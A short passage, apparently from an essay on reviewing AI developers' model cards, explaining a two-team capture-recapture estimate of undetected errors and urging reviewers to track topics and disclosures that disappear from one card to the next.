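A low number of reported errors is also hard to interpret, because the card may be accurate or the reviewers may have missed things. Having two teams review the card separately can give a rough idea of which is true. Suppose one team finds eight errors, the other finds six, and four of these are the same. The second team found half of the first team's errors. If it also found about half of all the errors in the card, its six errors are half of a total of about 12. The teams found ten different errors between them, so about two remain. Biologists use this method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. The estimate will be too low if some errors are so well hidden that neither team could have found them.

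Someone has to compare each card with the one before it and list the topics, tests and admissions that have disappeared, because none of these measures would reveal that developers were becoming more secretive in response to criticism. Simula did part of this when it noticed that Anthropic no longer disclosed certain details about contamination. A developer may have a good reason to drop a test, such as that scores on it can't go any higher, and should give that reason in the card. If the missing items are mainly those that drew criticism last time, reviewers should ask the developer to restore them and check whether its rivals publish them.
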